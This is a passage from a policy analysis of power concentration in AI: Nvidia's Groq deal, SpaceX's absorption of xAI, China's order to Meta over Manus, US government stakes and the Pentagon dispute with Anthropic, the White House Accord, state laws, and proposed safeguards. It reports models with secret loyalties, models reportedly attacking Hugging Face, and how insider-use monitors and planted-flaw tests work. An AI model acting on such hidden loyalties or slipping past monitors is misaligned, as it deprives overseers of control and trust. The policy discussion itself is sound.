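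Nvidia's deal with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, is the main American test. Warren and Blumenthal (2026), two Democratic senators, wrote to Nvidia that the $20 billion deal appeared "structured to evade scrutiny". *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) gives the price as $17 billion. Groq's previous valuation was $7 billion (许, *规避反垄断审查*), so Nvidia paid at least twice that for the staff it wanted and a licence that Groq could also sell to others. That price is hard to explain unless Nvidia was getting most of the company's value.

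Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said in January 2026 that his agency was starting to examine whether companies used such deals to avoid merger review. In September, Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) said that the Justice Department was investigating the Groq deal. According to PYMNTS, the department began its investigation soon after the deal was announced and sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Nvidia called the deal an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* objects that this defends the deal's result, not its structure, but expects investigators to have trouble proving a motive. They could seek fines but are unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal.

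The fine for failing to notify a merger is a little over $50,000 a day. From the announcement on 24 December 2025 to the news of the investigation on 9 September 2026, it would total about $14 million, or 0.07% of the $20 billion deal. That is a small price for Nvidia if a review would have delayed the deal by several months or given a court the chance to stop it. Ferguson's warning evidently did not deter Nvidia, the company it concerned most. Seven months later, Nvidia planned to pay Poolside, an AI developer, $6 billion for a licence and $1 billion for shares.

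### How SpaceX absorbed xAI

On Saturday 31 January 2026, SpaceX signed an agreement to buy xAI, and it closed the deal the following Monday. Philyaw and Curriden (2026), in *Dallas Dealmaker Co-Leads Earth-Shattering $1.25T SpaceX Merger*, report a value of $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI. No competition authority is known to have reviewed the deal.

SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) gave xAI's shareholders 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each of their own. Ordinary xAI shares became SpaceX Class A shares, and those with extra votes became Class B shares, which carry ten votes each after the listing. Employees could take $75.46 a share in cash instead. The agreement made closing conditional on shareholder approval and the absence of any legal ban, but not on antitrust clearance.

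The American agencies probably never received a filing. Their rules exempt a deal when one person controls both the buyer and the target by holding at least half the votes for each company's directors. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the merger as one "between entities under common control". That is an accounting description, and no agency has confirmed that the exemption applied. But SpaceX closed the merger in two days, and an ordinary filing would usually have required a 30-day wait.

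Other reviewers had even weaker grounds to intervene. British and European merger law apply when someone gains control of a company or moves to a higher level of control, and Musk already had control. CFIUS had no foreign buyer to review. The agreement allowed for a notice to the defence agency that oversees companies with classified contracts, but that agency's job is to protect secrets and guard against foreign influence.

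A full review might not have changed much. SpaceX and xAI did not sell competing products, so the merger would not have changed the market-share index. The agencies could have worried that SpaceX would favour xAI over other developers that wanted to launch satellites or put data centres in orbit, but Musk could have ordered SpaceX to do that before the merger too.

xAI's preferred shareholders were the likeliest outsiders to refuse. A majority of their votes had to approve the merger, separately from the vote of all shareholders. At SpaceX, and among xAI's shareholders as a whole, a simple majority of the votes was enough, and xAI's entire board was one director. But xAI had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes, so its investors had good reason to swap their shares for stock in a successful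 company.

The merger left Musk in charge of xAI and removed people who could have made demands of him. xAI became a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX, so its preferred shareholders lost their separate vote, and it no longer had to raise money on its own. SpaceX's satellite business made an adjusted profit of $7.1 billion in 2025, according to Semafor, and the listing in June raised far more. SpaceX's lenders have much less reason to insist on conditions for xAI than xAI's own lenders had, and SpaceX can choose from many more lenders.

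xAI had itself bought the social network X in March 2025, in another deal between companies that Musk controlled. Within about ten months he had put a social network, a frontier developer, and a rocket and satellite company under one parent. People worried about concentrated power would want someone to examine that combination. Merger law treats it as a man rearranging his own property.

### China's order to Meta

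China stopped Meta from keeping Manus, an AI start-up that had already left China. Manus makes an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports for users. Its parent, founded in 2022, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan before it moved to Singapore in summer 2025 and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought Manus that December for $2 billion and told Fortune that no Chinese ownership would remain.

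China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, reviewed Meta's purchase of Manus as a foreign investment that might threaten national security. In March 2026 the authorities barred Manus's two co-founders from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). On 27 April the agency prohibited the investment in a one-line statement and told the parties to withdraw. The law firm O'Melveny (2026) notes that Meta had closed the deal four months earlier and had already integrated Manus's operations.

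Meta gave way, and in August some of Manus's former investors, including the Chinese technology group Tencent, bought the company back for $2 billion (Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer*, 2026). The American firm Benchmark, Manus's largest shareholder before the sale to Meta, did not take part. Manus deleted some users' data from the months when Meta owned it, and by September it was independent again under its founders (Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses*, 2026).

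Meta was still exposed after the deal closed because China had other ways to hurt both sides. The founders were in China and could not leave. Meta's services are blocked there, but Chinese advertisers who sell abroad brought it more than $18 billion in 2024, about nine times the price of Manus. In the bargaining inequality, L stayed high after closing, and p was close to 1 because the agency did not have to persuade an independent court first.

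The order stopped a very large American company from owning one start-up, but it returned the start-up to investors led by a very large Chinese company. It was also a reminder to founders that the state could detain them in the country until a sale fell through. A state that is this hard to refuse can spread power among companies and still increase its own.

### Whether competition law can take in political power

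Some people think competition review is the best tool against concentrated power because it can change who owns what, and such changes need little supervision afterwards. An authority can act against any large company, including one whose founder holds most of the votes and doesn't need a charity official's consent. Robert Pitofsky, who later chaired the FTC, argued in 1979 that Congress had also meant antitrust law to guard against the political pressure that concentrated wealth can exert.

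Robert Bork, a legal scholar and later a judge, had argued the year before that antitrust law's only proper aim was consumers' welfare. American courts have mostly followed him since, judging mergers by their effects on prices, output, quality and innovation. Evidence that a merged company could intimidate a legislature, or that its chief executive could misuse a secret model, does not help prove that the merger would harm competition.

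The two concerns still overlap in some deals:

| Event | Effect on competition | Effect on concentrated power | Can merger review stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading developer buys another | One fewer rival | Fewer independent groups with comparable systems | Yes |
| A supplier hires a start-up's core team | May remove a future rival | Usually small for one deal, larger for a series | Sometimes, often too late |
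| A founder merges two companies he controls | Usually none | Outsiders lose votes and occasions to bargain | Rarely |
| A developer pulls far ahead through its own research | Possibly a monopoly | Potentially extreme | No, because there is no merger |
| Executives get unchecked use of an unreleased model | None | Potentially extreme | No |

In the first case, a judge who considered only prices and innovation would probably reach the same result as one who followed Forethought's advice on dispersing capabilities. This makes merger review a useful safeguard. If one of the leading developers ran out of money, competition authorities might be the only officials able to stop a stronger rival from buying it.

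Monopoly law can be used against a dominant developer that grew on its own, but only if it excluded rivals unfairly, and such cases take years. Competition law has no remedy for a chief executive whom nobody checks, because even a market with five developers can have one at each company.

More competition can also make AI more dangerous by pushing developers to rush. But if OpenAI kept its charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI first, both companies could face an antitrust investigation, because antitrust law targets agreements not to compete. An authority would need to weigh safety against competition, but the merger test gives it little room to do so.

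Officials have done more in 2026 to announce scrutiny than to widen their powers. The FTC has made licence-and-hire deals an enforcement priority, but Congress has not rewritten the merger test. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) asked the agencies to use existing laws. The European Commission has been revising its merger guidelines since 2025, but these govern how it judges a merger, not which deals it may review. British ministers have promised to make the material influence test more predictable for companies, which is more likely to narrow the test than widen it. Requiring companies to report any large licence bought together with a start-up's core staff would close the gap that Nvidia used and give the agencies a waiting period in which to bargain, though only about competition.

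## When the national government uses its own bargaining power

China could undo Meta's purchase of Manus because it controlled several things that Meta and Manus's founders needed. The US government has similar power over American AI companies. It licenses chip exports, subsidises chip factories, buys AI for the armed forces, and can oppose mergers and foreign investments. The president can also attack a company in public and frighten its customers. Since 2025 the Trump administration has used these powers to get shares, money and promises.

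### What the government took from steel and chip companies

| Company | What it needed | What the government obtained | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel, June 2025 | Approval of its sale to Nippon Steel | One "golden share" with vetoes, and one director | Foreign investment law |
| Intel, August 2025 | $8.9bn of federal grants | 9.9% of its shares, and warrants for up to 5% more | The CHIPS and Science Act, which does not expressly mention taking shares |
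| Nvidia and AMD, August 2025 | Licences to sell certain chips to China | 15% of the revenue, later 25% on more powerful chips | None published at first; an import tariff since January 2026 |

The golden share in U.S. Steel pays no dividend and never expires. Without the government's consent, the company cannot move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, send jobs or production abroad, delay its promised investments or close certain plants early. The charter names Donald Trump and requires consent from him or someone he designates while he is president. After that, the Treasury and Commerce departments decide.

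The share had an effect within three months. U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company dropped the plan after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told its chief executive that the president would block it. Lutnick did not have to sue or prove a breach, whereas California would have to do both to enforce most of its agreement with OpenAI.

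Intel's deal followed public pressure from Trump, who demanded on 7 August 2025 that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his Chinese investments. Fifteen days later Intel agreed to give the government 433.3 million shares in return for grants that it had been awarded but not yet received. The government took no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters, which gave management a friendly bloc of nearly 10%. In taking shares, the government gave up conditions on Intel's conduct, including most of the project milestones that Intel had to meet, and its right to share in profits from the subsidised factories.

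The payments from Nvidia and AMD had the weakest legal basis. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 2018 statute forbids charging a fee for an export licence application. In January 2026 the administration switched to a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips. Chips bound for China, which are mostly made in Taiwan, pass through the United States for testing, so the government can collect the money as a tax on imports.

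Nobody had much reason to challenge the original arrangement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chipmaker could sell China $10 billion of chips that cost $4 billion to make. Refusing the government's terms would cost it $6 billion of profit, and p in the bargaining inequality is close to 1 because nobody else can issue the licence. Giving up 15% of revenue would cost $1.5 billion and giving up 25% would cost $2.5 billion, so the chipmaker would pay either sum rather than go to court. An ordinary taxpayer would struggle to show the personal injury needed to sue. A term of doubtful legality can therefore last as long as both sides prefer it to no deal.

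### Proposals for a public stake in AI developers

In June 2026 Trump said the government might take shares in AI developers too, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Anthropic was not taking part. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted that no legal mechanism existed for such a plan. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half.

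The next month the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) links the talks to scrutiny in Washington over the misuse of advanced models and whether Americans would share in the industry's wealth. Sam Altman wanted every leading AI company to give a 5% stake to US sovereign funds, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. No developer is known to have handed over any shares by early December.

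*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the problem of a regulator owning part of a company it regulates. At OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, and a safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the government $6.25 billion. But the government already has a larger interest in AI profits through the 21% corporate income tax. The stake would add a reason to favor particular companies. If OpenAI gave shares and Anthropic did not, the government would gain whenever OpenAI won a customer from Anthropic.

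Ordinary shares would give the government as little control over these companies as they give other investors. A golden share like the one in U.S. Steel could give it a great deal of control. If a company needed the president's consent to release a model or refuse a government customer, one official would hold a veto that no court had reviewed and no legislature had voted on. OpenAI's Foundation could stop the company from creating some kinds of voting shares, but it might not want to oppose a president whose goodwill the company needed.

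### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The strongest pressure the government is known to have put on an AI developer was meant to remove safeguards. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow it to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that might serve foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

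Anthropic could afford to lose its contract, which was worth up to $200 million. The designation was a bigger threat because it could drive away defence contractors and anyone else who feared offending the government. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while that case continued.

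Anthropic could challenge these measures because the government had taken formal action against it. If a company gives in to a private threat, a court has no such action to review. The public also hears about this kind of bargaining mainly when a company refuses, so it probably happens more often than the record shows.

Other developers have cooperated without a public fight. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). These reviews could catch dangerous capabilities early. The executive branch also learns what the most advanced systems can do before Congress or the public does.

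### What the companies promised in the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, for xAI and its parent SpaceX (Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026)). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Amazon had joined a White House pledge in March about the electricity costs of data centres (White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026)).

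The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and in use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
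3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

This closely resembles how listed companies have their accounts audited. Jay Clayton, who chairs the administration's AI task force, used to chair the SEC. But a financial auditor in the United States follows standards the company cannot write, and a separate body inspects the auditor. The Accord has no equivalent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter accreditation, but the objection is sound, because a company that chooses its auditor, pays it and decides what it may examine can avoid most unwelcome findings.

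The Accord set no dates, but the White House announced deadlines after Clayton's task force met the six companies on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. The last commitment is worded more weakly. Each company "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

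The board committees will probably be weakest where control is most concentrated. Musk at SpaceX and Zuckerberg at Meta can each replace a director who challenges him. At OpenAI, the existing Safety and Security Committee could serve this role.

A developer can also ignore its internal team's work. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had disregarded staff concerns about security months before its models attacked Hugging Face. Company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing.

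### What the companies got, and what a breach would cost

The government promised nothing in the reported terms of the Accord. The Accord's main benefit to the companies was political. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) cites a September poll in which three-quarters of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage, and midterm elections were five weeks away. The Accord let Trump respond without the legislation he opposed. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but gave no date. Trump also backed more data centres when he announced the pact, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), though there is no evidence that he offered this in exchange.

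The companies gave up little. Most of them already tested their models and worked with outside evaluators, so c in the inequality was small. The new duties were also easier to accept because their main American rivals were accepting them at the same time.

The Accord has no penalty for a company that breaks it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. Duball noticed that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies for deceiving consumers. The law against deceiving consumers may still apply if a company advertises an audit that never happened. Five of the six signatories are listed or have a listed parent, so a false statement to investors about an audit could lead to a securities claim. SpaceX's shareholders would have to bring such a claim in private arbitration. None of these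 laws would punish a company that openly announced it was leaving the Accord.

Informal punishment is more plausible. The task force's vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who in January announced the FTC's scrutiny of licence-and-hire deals, and Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic. Nvidia needs export licences, and all six companies have reason to want federal contracts or friendly treatment in a merger review. The threat of losing these can be stronger than a fine, but it need not be tied to the Accord. An administration could overlook a breach by a friendly company and hold up a licence for one that had kept every promise but criticised the president.

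### Whether one office should hold this power

Supporters of national bargaining argue that nobody else is strong enough to bargain with these companies. The Accord is some evidence for this. Within about nine weeks of its signing, six companies had given the White House dates, whereas California and Delaware had taken about a year to reach terms with OpenAI alone. A national government can also bargain with all the leading developers together, so that none loses by accepting a burden first.

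In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the Accord a positive step in many ways and a path towards a standard of self-regulation, but leaves other questions open. Zuckerberg told reporters that the companies regarded the Accord as a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump, argued that security laws would punish companies that neglected the dangers. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done. One such case, a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, has begun.

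Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the Accord lets developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). Representative Ro Khanna welcomed independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. His proposal would fix much of the problem with company-controlled audits. But if the agency answered to the president, the White House would also get a detailed view of every leading developer's systems, so Congress would need to limit what officials could do with that information.

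Critics of executive bargaining worry more about who sets the terms than about how strict they are. Wheeler, in *The empty national AI policy framework*, asks whether the rules for AI will come from "those who wield its power" or from democratic institutions. In the U.S. Steel deal, the president obtained a veto in his own name. In the chip deals, the administration collected money on terms that Congress had not approved. Terms set by statute can also be bad, but the next president cannot quietly change them.

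The supporters are right about the government's strength, but its record does not show it using that strength to limit concentrated power. It bargained with U.S. Steel for jobs and plants, with chipmakers for money and shares, and with Anthropic for fewer restrictions on military use. It obtained its main safety commitments from AI developers through a document that set no penalty for breaking them. A future administration might use the same powers better, but it would be just as free to misuse them.

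### How state laws compare

Three states have passed laws that address some of the same issues. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes New York's law, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| | Who is bound | What outsiders can see | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies, by a voluntary promise | The Accord's text; no duty to publish audit results | Nobody, under its own terms |
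| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models; the main duties apply above $500m in yearly revenue | The law and each company's safety framework; serious incidents go to the state within 15 days | The attorney general, with fines of up to $1m per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers with over $500m in yearly revenue | The law and each company's safety framework; serious incidents go to the state within 72 hours | The attorney general, with fines of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones |
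| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | The law; yearly independent audits begin in 2028 | The state |

Microsoft and Amazon could decline to sign the Accord, but the state laws bind any company whose models and revenue bring it within their scope, whether or not it agrees. A new governor also cannot repeal those laws alone.

If the companies keep to their dates under the Accord, they will have hired auditors at least a year before Illinois requires an audit. California passed the first law on audit standards in September, according to The News International. The law might eventually give those auditors firmer standards to work from than a company's own rules.

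SB 53 also goes further on systems that a company never releases, by requiring large developers to send California's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries aren't public and cover mass casualties and enormous damage, not an executive's quiet misuse of a model. They still give officials outside Washington some information about unreleased systems, but no state law can regulate how the federal government uses AI.

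State fines are too small to deter a company of OpenAI's size, and the federal government may try to remove the state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome. The administration was putting the same kind of pressure on state legislatures that it had put on Intel. Congress has so far failed to agree on overriding state AI laws or replacing them with a national one. If it overrode them without a replacement, the Accord would be the main set of safety commitments covering several developers, and the president would decide what to do when one of them broke it.

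## Which conditions would limit concentrated power

Most conditions that outsiders have obtained from AI developers concern who sits on the board, who votes and whether the company may release a model. A chief executive could comply with nearly all of them and still use an unreleased model for private ends. OpenAI's agreement with California contains no rule about which insiders may use its most capable systems, although the company's June policy agenda lists "Democratization" first among its five principles (OpenAI, 2026).

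That gap leaves insiders free to direct a company's AI without checks, which is one of the three routes to concentrated power. Another starts with a company that outgrows its rivals and regulators, and the third with a head of state. In Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued for safeguards on AI systems as well as on the people who own them. Later researchers have worked out these safeguards in more detail. The safeguards have little track record, and 80,000 Hours concedes that nobody yet knows what works because so few people have tried anything.

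### How the recommended measures would work inside a company

A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately trained it to serve a particular person or organisation without telling its users or auditors. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* gives xAI's Grok 4 as an example of how such a model might behave. In July 2025, Grok 4 turned out to be consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this.

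To look for a secret loyalty, auditors can give a model pairs of tasks that differ only in who stands to gain. They might ask it to investigate accounting fraud by its own company's chief executive, then by an executive at an unrelated firm, and compare how thoroughly it works. They would repeat the test for directors, large shareholders and senior officials. Such tests can miss a well-hidden loyalty, as *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* warns, so auditors also need to see how the company trained the model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends recording the source of training data and every change to it in storage that accepts new entries but no edits.

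Outsiders can learn from published rules how a model should behave, including what it should refuse to do for its own developer. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, but *The Enlightened Absolutists* objects that the company writes, interprets and enforces the document and can rewrite it the next day. An enforceable condition would require notice of any change and apply the rules to internal models as well. It would also have to address "helpful-only" models, which follow any instruction. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends restricting access to them.

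Companies can also make sure that nobody directs the most capable systems alone. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to approve a model before the company deploys it. Software then checks that the model's digital fingerprint matches that of the approved version, so nobody can secretly substitute another. This check is harder during training, because the model and its fingerprint keep changing.

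Executives are a special problem for such a system because, according to Banerjee and Aarne, they can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the people who review it. At least one approver should therefore be someone the chief executive cannot dismiss. Suppose a chief executive wants a tenth of the company's computing power for a confidential project that uses a helpful-only model. The head of security, who works for the chief executive, might feel obliged to agree. But a staff member who answers to the nonprofit's safety committee could refuse, and the computers would not start the job without both approvals.

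Records of internal use let outsiders check afterwards who ran which model, for what purpose and with how much computing, but there are far too many for people to read them all. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents running at any one time in August 2026. Its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of those. The monitors mainly look for AI that misbehaves, so they may not flag an AI that faithfully carries out an executive's improper order. But only a few people can start a very large project, so auditors could read all of their requests.

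Auditors could also test whether the reviewers are paying attention. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting deliberate flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security already does something similar by projecting fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. To test for misuse by insiders, an auditor could send a forbidden request from a senior executive's account and see whether anyone reports it.

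Protected whistleblowers can explain what a log leaves out, such as the real purpose of a project. A condition would let staff take evidence to the safety committee or a state official without losing their jobs or shares, even if their confidentiality agreements forbid it. This protection will weaken as AI replaces the staff who might have spoken up, so reliable records will become more important.

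A developer could share capabilities among several parties by giving a new model to independent safety researchers, cybersecurity defenders and more than one public body at about the same time as its own executives start using it. Each recipient adds a place from which someone could steal or misuse the model. Sharing it with one powerful office first could also concentrate power further. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that an executive order gives parts of the US government privileged access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

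### Matching conditions to dangers

The table adds four conditions that have come up in negotiations over developers' structure. "Insiders", "company" and "state" stand for the three routes to concentrated power.

| Condition | Route it addresses | Has any known deal secured it? | Who could demand it, and when | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Insiders, state | No | Attorneys general at a restructuring; governments when they buy AI | Auditors' tests and training records, though both can miss it |
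| Published rules for models | Insiders, state | No; companies publish them voluntarily | Governments when they buy AI; investors before a listing | The model breaks its rules, or staff reveal a secret version |
| No one person directs the best internal systems | Insiders | No | Attorneys general at a restructuring; lenders in a rescue | A job runs with only one approval in the log |
| Records of internal use | Insiders, and partly company | No; SB 53 requires only risk summaries | Attorneys general; lenders; CFIUS, if a foreign investor gains special rights | Gaps in the log, or planted cases that nobody reports |
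| Protected whistleblowers | All three | No; SB 53 protects some staff by law | Attorneys general; investors; legislatures at any time | Retaliation complaints and lawsuits |
| Shared access to capabilities | Insiders, company | Partly, through Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research | Suppliers when they invest; competition authorities at a merger | A recipient gets access late or not at all |
| Profit caps | Company | OpenAI had them until October 2025 | The first investors and founders; hardly anyone later | Company accounts |
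| Independent directors | Insiders | Yes, at OpenAI | Attorneys general; stock exchanges and investors at a listing | Disclosures of directors' business ties |
| Notice of a change of control | Insiders, and state if an official gains control | Yes, at OpenAI | Attorneys general at a restructuring | A deal closes without notice |
| Limits on founder votes | Insiders | Partly; OpenAI's nonprofit must approve most new voting shares | Investors acting together before a listing | Charter and share filings |

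Outsiders have secured conditions on boards and votes, but hardly any on how a company uses its own systems. Attorneys general and investors are used to negotiating over directors and shares but are unfamiliar with access logs. The two kinds of condition depend on each other. An independent director who never sees the logs has little information to act on, and an auditor who finds misuse needs a director or official with the power to stop it.

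Conditions on a single developer are least effective at limiting the power of a company that outgrows everyone else. A profit cap limits how much wealth the company's owners can take out, but its managers could still use its AI to influence politics. Restoring a cap once investors own uncapped shares would also require them to give up their gains. A tax on very large profits could achieve some of what a cap does and would apply to every developer.

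Agreements with companies also do little to limit a head of state's power. Forethought explains that government contracts often require a developer to keep none of the data, so the company cannot see how officials use its models. It wants legislation that would require the government to log its use of AI, require automatic warnings to a court or congressional committee, and let national security whistleblowers speak to Congress.

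### Redrafting the annual report

Clause 17 of the California Attorney General's memorandum requires OpenAI to publish "fully public reports at least annually that demonstrate its progress toward its mission". The company could satisfy this with a list of grants and useful products. Not for Private Gain has proposed eight topics for the report, including how directors handle their divided loyalties and how OpenAI would carry out its promise to stop competing with a careful rival. These would reveal much more about the nonprofit's oversight, but none of them asks directly who can use the company's unreleased models. A version aimed at concentrated power could read as follows:

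1. By 31 January each year, OpenAI publishes a report on the previous calendar year. It lists, by job title, everyone who could use the most capable unreleased models without the usual safeguards, and every occasion on which one person could do so alone.
2. The report describes the ten largest internal uses of those models and names who approved each. It also names any government, company or individual that received exclusive or early access.
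3. The report includes the results of tests for hidden loyalties, changes to the models' rules, the safety committee's requests and the company's responses, and the number and outcome of staff complaints.
4. The safety committee chooses an auditor from a list approved by the attorney general, and OpenAI pays. The auditor has had no other business with OpenAI for three years, checks the report against the original logs, and sends its findings to the attorney general and management on the same day.
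5. OpenAI may put trade secrets and security details in a confidential annex for the attorney general, but the public report must say what kind of information it leaves out.
6. OpenAI pays $10 million for each day that a complete report is late. Until it publishes one, it may not sell new shares to the public, and its senior executives receive no bonuses or stock. After 30 days, the attorney general may appoint a monitor at OpenAI's expense.
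7. Every two years, the parties update the list of contents. If they cannot agree, the old list stays in force.

The auditor's terms matter most, because OpenAI would otherwise be describing its own conduct. OpenAI has protocols for the outside groups it admitted in November, covering disputes, interviews with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The state could start from those protocols and remove OpenAI's freedom to end the audit. The state should also fix the audit's scope in advance. Pistillo and colleagues report that in the most extensive outside assessment of a developer so far, redactions hid most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on how much computing went to safety fell out of scope midway.

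A daily fine would not be enough on its own. Suppose OpenAI is about to raise $80 billion in a listing and expects a damaging report to lower the share price by 1%, which would cost it $800 million. Publishing 60 days late, after the sale, would bring a fine of $600 million. If OpenAI sees an 80% chance that the state will collect, the expected fine is $480 million, so delay is cheaper. The ban on selling shares removes this incentive because the listing cannot go ahead until the report is out. The draft does not punish OpenAI by halting its releases, because its executives would still have the models during a halt.

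Both OpenAI's nonprofit and its operating company would have to sign the new clause. The state should also ask a judge to enter the terms as a court order, because California courts can refuse to enforce a fixed payment in a contract if it was unreasonable when the parties agreed to it.

### Redrafting the 21-day notice

Under clause 19, OpenAI's nonprofit must warn California 21 days before it consents to certain changes, such as a change of control. The clause does not mention exclusive access to a model, which could shift more power than a sale of shares. Clause 11 separately promises advance notice of changes to the safety committee's authority but sets no number of days. A stronger version could combine the two:

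1. OpenAI gives the attorneys general of California and Delaware 90 days' notice of every change that clause 19 covers now. It gives the same notice before the nonprofit surrenders its governance stock, before any person or group gains more than a quarter of the votes for directors, before anyone receives exclusive access to an unreleased frontier model, and before the safety committee loses any authority.
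2. The change may not take effect during the notice period. Either attorney general may extend the period once by 60 days. If one of them sues, OpenAI waits for the judge's first ruling.
3. OpenAI publishes the notice within five working days, leaving out only trade secrets and security details.
4. OpenAI's charter denies votes to any shares it issues in breach of this clause. Every exclusive contract must allow OpenAI to withdraw access if it failed to give notice.
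5. In an emergency, the two attorneys general may jointly shorten the wait if they publish their reasons.
6. If a government demands access by law, OpenAI informs both attorneys general the same day unless the law forbids it.

Suppose OpenAI sends a complete notice on 1 March that it plans to create a special share giving its executives a majority of the votes. Under the present terms, the nonprofit could consent on 22 March, which would leave the state three weeks to hire experts, understand the deal and persuade a judge to intervene. Under the new terms, OpenAI would have to wait until 30 May, or 29 July if either state extended the period. Investors and employees would know about the plan throughout.

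A state cannot use such a clause to overrule a valid federal order. If the White House demanded exclusive use of a model under a federal statute, notice would at best give someone time to challenge the demand in court or tell Congress. If the order were secret, notice might not do even that.

### Whether companies would refuse or leave

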